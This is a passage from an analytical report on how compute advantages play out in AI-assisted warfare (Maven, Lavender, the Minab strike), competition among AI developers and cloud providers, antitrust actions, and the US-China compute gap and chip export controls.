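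The forecasts also affected the war. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* argues that pessimism about Ukraine restricted military aid before the invasion, because weapons seemed pointless if the war would end before they could make a difference. If Kyiv had fallen for lack of those weapons, the forecasts would have looked accurate.

### AI in Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine now uses AI mostly for narrow tasks, such as finding vehicles in drone video. Some attack drones steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight, when jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that self-steering raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures rest largely on what Ukrainian officials and developers told her. Russia uses such drones too, so the improvement hasn't given Ukraine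 a lasting lead.

In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Ukraine's defence ministry reports 70 percent for the detection system trained on its own archive, but neither figure comes from an independent test.

In Gaza, Israel used AI to find targets much faster than people could. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that the military used to find about 50 targets a year there, but a machine found 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is a 730-fold increase in the rate, but the figures are the military's own and don't show how many of the new targets were worth attacking.

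The Israeli magazine *+972* reported on a different system, Lavender, in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that checks had found about 10 percent of the names to be wrong. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare sources. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior leaders in two years of war, but the organization survived and agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025.

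### Maven, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a program to search drone video, is the United States' longest-running use of AI in combat. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since, but no newer figures are public.

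Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, and the larger number of strikes accounts for the rest of the increase in deaths.

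AI may not have caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. To separate the effect of AI from that of the looser rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that even the total for Iraq and Syria is classified.

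One case from Syria became public. During the 2019 raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and American helicopters attacked it. The survivor said the passengers were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven did much more than search video. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how the current version, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen. The system suggests and ranks targets, and proposes which unit should attack with which weapon. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

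American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, they hit more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The claim that AI made this possible comes mainly from people with a stake in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said the tools let American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. The Pentagon's chief AI officer called Maven revolutionary at a Palantir conference.

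AI plausibly saved a lot of time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. But it also describes a list of targets that human analysts had built over decades, so much of the work for the first day may have been finished long before. Accounts of what the AI model Claude contributed conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

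The strikes didn't produce a decisive result. They killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, and his son succeeded him. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

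Iran had no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence can't explain why such a large lead failed to settle the war. A government can survive the destruction of 13,000 targets if it keeps enough missiles and boats to make a strait dangerous. The United States could have tried to occupy the country, but that would have taken soldiers and public support, which Maven doesn't supply.

### The school in Minab

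On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a naval base. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

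At first officials blamed people rather than AI. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti argued in March that AI might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school. In September Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal inquiry had also found excessive trust in AI, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

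These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong label in the database, and Maven, which according to Bloomberg recommended the site, relied on that database. A slower process would have given reviewers more time to question the label, but they had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting it. With over 1,000 targets in a day, even a 1 percent error rate would mean more than ten wrong strikes.

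The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. After a strike like this, intelligence analysts would normally review all available images and assess how it affected the wider mission. Egypt Independent reports that nobody had ordered that review, and that it had not begun by early July. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of its AI-assisted operations.

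## Competition between firms: prices, contracts and investigations

Companies learn much sooner than armies whether a lead is valuable, because dissatisfied customers can leave within days. If a lead in compute tended to grow, one firm should be getting further ahead of the others and raising its prices while losing few customers. The market for AI models hasn't followed this pattern so far, though the market for the compute behind them sometimes has.

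### Why the market may concentrate

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain why a few developers might end up with most of the market. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train an AI model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and then very little for each answer. A firm with twice as many customers can therefore spread its training cost over twice as many sales. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a firm that sells in many industries can spread the cost further.

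How many firms can survive depends on whether costs or sales grow faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers pay developers $12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that each developer must spend $2 billion a year on training to keep up. If they share the market equally, six developers can break even. If the training cost then triples every year while the $12 billion only doubles, four can break even after one year and two after two years. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models grew about threefold a year. They say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster in future.

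Newcomers also have to obtain scarce chips, private data and experienced researchers. These shortages reinforce each other, since researchers like to work at firms that have the chips, and a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave.

Korinek and Vipra are less worried about feedback from users, which they don't consider the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such feedback can favor a follower. If each new batch of data helps less than the last, the follower gains more from its next batch than the leader does. They worry more that a developer could use its best AI model to build the next one faster. This kind of self-improvement drove most of the runaway leads in RAND's equations.

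The comparison with social networks and other online platforms gives reasons both to doubt and to expect concentration among AI developers. Each new member makes a social network more useful to the others, which helped create those monopolies, but this effect is mostly missing from products like ChatGPT. However, platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before only one or a few remained. Competition between AI developers in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how many will remain in 2035.

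### Entry, exit and switching

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two AI models' answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's newest model led Google's by 37 points on a scale borrowed from chess, so users should have preferred it only 55 percent of the time:

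1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 0.55.

Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, but the amount required is large. Three smaller developers largely stopped competing in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google did so with Character.AI.

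Customers have also moved between AI companies. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, including Microsoft's sales of them. In the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reports, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. By June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, largely because of Anthropic's business customers. Axios added that the lead might not last, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

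Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI is one of the clearer cases of a developer passing a rival that had more chips. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025. Both companies, however, had far more computing power than most developers ever will.

Customers can also switch to open-weight models. Akimitsu finds that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many AI models. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, because people who use such a service like to shop around, and because it leaves out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it shows that customers who care about price can leave the leading American developers without much trouble.

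Prices fell quickly during this period. Within 20 months of GPT-4's release, OpenAI improved the model and cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent, or about 78 percent a year. Meta gave its Llama models away, though users still needed chips to run them.

Korinek and Vipra liken this to *Bertrand competition*, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Such prices leave little to pay for training, so investors have to cover the difference. Low prices would be expected both in a market that stays competitive and in one where firms take losses in the hope of a monopoly later. A better test will be whether prices rise after more developers drop out.

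### Rising chip rents

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting chips, by contrast, had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

Higher chip rents favor companies that bought their chips earlier. If rents rise 30 percent, a startup renting chips on a fixed budget gets 23 percent fewer hours of computing (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77), while Google's existing chips cost it no more.

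Small customers may be unable to get chips at any price. In 2023 one large cloud company wrote in an internal document that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed many chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips.

Shortages can also ease. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chip had already fallen in Asia by November 2026, so the 30 percent rise may be temporary.

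### Contracts between clouds and developers

Those internal documents come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust agencies. The study examines three partnerships using documents that the FTC ordered the companies to hand over.

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Cloud purchases the developer promised |
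|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

Much of the money cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as payment for computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that has to spend all of it on the investor's cloud, and providing the computing costs the cloud company $2.5 billion. The cloud company then in effect pays $2.5 billion for shares worth $4 billion. An ordinary investment fund gets no such discount, so it finds it hard to outbid a cloud company. The cloud company also takes less risk because it can use or resell the equipment if the developer fails, as one such company pointed out internally.

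The contracts also give the cloud companies a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions. At least one contract has a parity clause, which bars the developer from releasing a new AI model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, a form of distillation with the owner's permission.

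These terms make a developer dependent on a company that also competes with it. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work itself. Moving to another cloud is difficult even when the contract allows it, because the developer's engineers have to adapt its software to different chips.

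The developers have gained more freedom since the FTC collected its evidence. OpenAI signed up Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic added Microsoft and promised to buy $30 billion of its cloud services, while Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Exclusive contracts are hard to maintain when no single supplier has enough chips, and a developer that several cloud companies want as a customer can bargain with all of them.

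The FTC's staff did not find that any of this was illegal. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part. One of them, Ferguson, stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became the agency's chair a few days later.

### A rival's data center

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how dependent a leading developer can become. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter usage and revenue grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company ran short of compute and frustrated customers with usage limits.

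SpaceX struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In May, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic, despite Musk's public attacks on the company and its Claude models.

The deal soon grew. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the original terms as $1.25 billion a month for three years. By June that price covered about 325,000 chips at two sites. With 730 hours in a month, Anthropic was paying

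$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per chip per hour.

Epoch AI thinks this may include a large premium over normal rents. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

The arrangement could also end quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, finds that either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other. SpaceX could therefore take back all the chips by the end of May. Anthropic has signed other large deals, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classes $213.8 billion of them as deals that Anthropic's partners can cancel or that still need financing, buildings or approvals. Cape Fear Advisors expects only $4.3 billion of that computing before October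 2027.

SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other sales stayed the same, Anthropic would supply about half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to another customer, which is true as long as chips remain scarce.

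The lease also suggests that SpaceX doesn't expect the next few months of computing to decide the AI race, since a company that did would be unlikely to rent hundreds of thousands of chips to a competitor. SpaceX's technical trouble with Colossus 1 weakens that inference, and so does the short notice period, which Musk says SpaceX requested. The short notice lets SpaceX earn billions from the chips now and still take them back if it needs them.

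### Investigations and their results

In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities jointly warned about concentrated control of chips and other inputs, and about partnerships that could weaken competition. Their cases since then have had little effect on the AI market.

| Authority | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff | treated as a merger and cleared, September 2024 |
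| UK | Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic | outside merger law, September and November 2024 |
| UK | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | outside merger law, March 2025 |
| UK | cloud computing | found that Amazon and Microsoft had market power, July 2025 |
| EU | Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai | cleared without conditions, December 2024 |
| EU | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | opened inquiries into stricter rules, November 2025 |
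| US court | Google's search monopoly | banned exclusive deals for its Gemini app, September 2025 |
| China | Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox | preliminary finding of a violation, September 2025 |

Merger law fits these partnerships badly because it applies mainly when one company has gained control or influence over another, and a minority stake combined with a long supply contract may not count. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had strongly influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review.

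In the American case against Google, the judge barred the company from paying for exclusive distribution of its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025 because a sale might have unintended effects. Forcing out a large investor could have hurt Anthropic, one of Google's strongest competitors in AI.

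### The case for scale

Large firms can also lower prices. Marciniak, who is mostly critical of them, accepts that they can speed up innovation and make sophisticated tools widely available. The FTC's documents partly support this. Developers got larger discounts on computing than some that cloud companies advertise, and one participant estimated that designing chips with its partner had improved the chips' performance for the price.

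A merger between a supplier and its customer can reduce the final price by removing a markup. Suppose one cloud company sells computing to one developer. Each unit costs the cloud company $20 to provide, and the number of units people buy is 100 minus the final price in dollars. If each company separately sets the price that earns it the most, the cloud company charges the developer $60, the developer adds $20, and customers pay $80. A merged company would earn the most by charging customers $60, and it would sell twice as many units.

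This argument is weaker when developers compete. If several of them undercut each other until none adds a markup, customers pay $60 without any merger. That is close to the market Korinek and Vipra describe, so merging cloud providers with developers probably wouldn't reduce prices much by removing a markup.

A better argument for having a single firm is that competing developers waste money by training similar models. If five firms each spend $10 billion on models that do nearly the same things, a single firm could have saved $40 billion. But that firm would also have had less reason to cut prices or try a different method. The 92 percent fall in OpenAI's costs came while rivals were catching up, and OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a competitor took first place on the leaderboard. The record so far supports having several large firms more than having one.

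### What remedies can reach

Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer may have absorbed a startup's secrets before a court can reverse the deal. To catch deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, these powers would have to cover mass hiring and licensing as well as purchases. But blocking a deal might not save the startup, which may close if it can't afford the next round of training.

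Access rules would make a dominant company serve competitors on the same terms as its own products. They could help a business that depends on one AI model or cloud, but they do less in a shortage, when a cloud company can treat everyone equally and still turn most of them away.

*Interoperability* rules make it easier to move between suppliers, for example by requiring common formats. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers for switching. This will help an ordinary business move its files. Switching is harder for a frontier developer, which must first find a supplier with hundreds of thousands of chips available and then rewrite its software to run on different chips.

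Public compute would give universities and small firms access to chips that a government pays for. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while Colossus 1 has computing capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s. The EU's planned gigafactories would have around 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to train serious AI models. But the EU set aside 20 billion euros in total for up to five of them, which is less than the roughly $37 billion a year that Anthropic's lease from SpaceX will cost at the full rate.

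Governments would have to spend far more to create a public competitor to the leading developers. Marciniak makes the more modest argument that universities need enough public compute to test companies' claims and find risks without depending on the firms they study. Isambard-AI is large enough to be useful for that.

All four remedies apply to companies that use or rent out chips, but the tightest bottlenecks are in making chips. A publicly funded data center still needs Nvidia's chips, TSMC's packaging and ASML's machines. If supply is fixed, public orders for chips leave fewer for everyone else.

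Antitrust law can reach some of the most concentrated layers, although Akimitsu concludes that foreign or state control puts them out of reach. Nvidia, which supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, is an American company, and ASML is based in the EU. Authorities can punish either for abusing its position, but they can't create a second ASML. That takes years of investment, which governments have begun to subsidize, with more than $50 billion in the United States (about 16 months of Anthropic's lease at the full rate), 43 billion euros in the EU and $47.5 billion in China's latest fund.

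Regulators in different countries can also place conflicting requirements on a company. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Two years later the United States banned the export of Nvidia's best chips to China. In 2025 China's regulator announced that Nvidia had apparently broken competition law. It gave few details, but Nvidia couldn't have supplied the banned chips to China without breaking American law.

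## Rivalry between states: what the compute gap has bought so far

Washington and Beijing give Nvidia conflicting orders because each wants its own country's AI developers to get ahead. The United States already has about seven to nine times as much compute as China. Yet by most estimates, the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Either the gap in compute matters less than its size suggests, or it affects something other than the quality of the best model.

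### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, explains how it measures the lag in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. It then estimates every model's ability θ and every task's difficulty δ together, assuming that the chance of success is

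1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

In April 2026, the newest Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind the leading American models. It performed much like GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the lag was only about two months.

CAISI's results show why the choice of tests matters so much.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford math contest | 99% | 96% |
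| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (public test) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (secret) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). Where GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of tasks, DeepSeek V4 should still solve about 89 percent, but where GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent, DeepSeek V4 should solve only about 42 percent. Easy tests therefore hide most of the gap. Developers may also have trained on public tests, which they can't do with secret ones.

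This makes percentage gaps nearly meaningless. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure for the US-China gap as 2.7 percent in April, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent in October. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 trails by 3 percent on the math contest but by 44 percent on rewriting programs.

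In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did much worse than the leading American models in tests of cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six.

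By December the gap looked wider. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Part of the change came from the index, which Artificial Analysis had made harder in late October by keeping more of its tests secret and using longer tasks. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long, difficult work.

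A lag of one month also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, a model seven months behind Anthropic's best would be as far behind in ability as a model 13 months behind at the old pace.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

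A lag of months is roughly what one should expect from the compute gap, because AI improves so fast. Developers have been using about four times as much compute for pre-training each year. Better software has been worth another doubling every six months, by the estimate in Sytsma's economic model, which makes another factor of four. Together these are equivalent to 16 times as much compute a year. If Chinese developers use the same methods as American ones but have only 1/*R* of the compute, their lag in years is

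ln *R* ÷ ln 16.

A sevenfold compute gap gives a lead of 8.4 months, and a ninefold gap gives 9.5 months. Parrack estimates a 3.5-fold gap between one leading company in each country, which gives 5.4 months. These figures are close to the measured averages of seven and eight months.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips for training and that progress continues at 16-fold a year. If progress were eightfold a year, a ninefold gap would amount to a lead of almost 13 months.

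It also assumes that Chinese developers know nearly everything American ones do. If their methods were a year behind too, the lag would be 14 to 16 months. The short lag is therefore largely consistent with the compute gap, but we still need to explain why Chinese developers' methods are so close to American ones.

### How methods and chips reach Chinese developers

Some of the methods for cutting costs came from China. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. 祁 credits DeepSeek with original inventions, but says American companies have since learned to cut costs too, which cancels much of the advantage. Reinforcement learning may also need a growing share of the compute, so savings in pre-training would reduce the total cost by less.

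Chinese developers learn other methods from published papers and free open-source code. They can get still more from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that about 24,000 accounts linked to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. It reported a larger campaign in September. Qi points out that these are Anthropic's findings and that the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details.

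Even at 5,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would come to 80 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a large training set in 2024. But a record of how a strong model reads a program, finds a fault, tests a repair and tries again is much more useful for training an agent than the few corrected lines of code. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how many months the exchanges saved them. American developers are now making such records harder to collect, so the answer should become clearer over the next year or so.

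Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and the usual compute ratios leave these chips out. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centers outside China. If Chinese developers rented another 5 percent of the world's compute, China's share would rise from 10 to 15 percent, and the American lead would shrink from about 7 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

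### Revenue and use

The compute gap is easiest to see in how many copies of a model a country can run and how many customers it can serve, which tests of the best model don't show because they measure one copy at a time. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which is close to the ratio in compute. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two well-known Chinese developers, combined.

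Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, because Chinese companies charge less and give many models away. If they charged a third as much for the same work, 10 percent of the revenue would mean 30 percent of the use. An American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own chips adds nothing to the developer's revenue. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a report that Chinese open models made up about 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

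The same commentary argues that the gap varies by use. It says Chinese models have nearly caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation, reading documents and making short videos. It estimates that they will need another one to two years to catch up in long programming tasks, and two to four years to win steady business from large companies worldwide, partly because foreign customers don't trust them. Long programming tasks also use the most compute, so the chip shortage probably hurts Chinese developers most in the work that customers pay most for.

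### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and extended them a year later to slower chips that Nvidia had made for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

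US policy toward China then changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that in April 2025 the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the American limits, and allowed them again three months later. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later arranged for Nvidia to sell the better H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 percent through a tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

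In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This time China's government was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing started letting some through in August, one license at a time. American licenses allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones.

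On November 19, 2026, the United States began restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A company now needs a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of Colossus 1. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, so the full effect won't be visible before 2027.

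The rule exposed a split inside the US government. The United States had most of the world's compute, but for years it had no single policy on who could use it. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

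Nvidia said on November 17 that it would stop selling H200s in China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier, partly over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and soon returned to the job. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had followed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government let Nvidia put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorized a subpoena for the commerce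 secretary in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters can point to Chinese executives who say the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes one, from a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge." 祁, who has no obvious reason to defend American policy, also lists the chip shortage first among the things slowing Chinese developers.

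Anthropic wants tighter controls and cites a study estimating that they would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the formula above, an 11-fold gap gives a lead of a little over 10 months, less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. To get a 12-month lead, the United States would also have to keep Chinese methods about three months behind. For a 24-month lead, it would have to keep them more than two years behind, which looks unachievable while researchers publish their work and customers can query the models. This could change if AI starts improving AI faster. Qi (祁) worries about this because American companies are sharing less with rivals and using their own models more to build the next ones.

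Opponents argue that the controls push Chinese customers toward Huawei. Huang has long said that American companies should compete for the Chinese market instead of giving it up. But Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had, which suggests that it wants to replace Nvidia whatever Washington allows. That weakens the case for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American chips.

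A better objection to the controls is their cost. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, although Nvidia says other buyers will take the chips. 虎嗅网 also credits the controls with making Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and domestic chips. Anthropic replies that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to efficient methods.

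The lag alone can't settle the argument over controls, because it has moved between 4 and 14 months since 2023 and nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without controls. Smuggling and rented chips have also weakened the controls. If the November rule holds and the lag is still around seven months at the end of 2027, the case for controls will be much weaker.

### The other 18 percent

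About 18 percent of new compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. None of them can match either leader alone, but they could matter as partners. If the United States could use all of their compute, it would have 90 percent of the total against China's 10. If China could use it all, the American lead would fall from about 7 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

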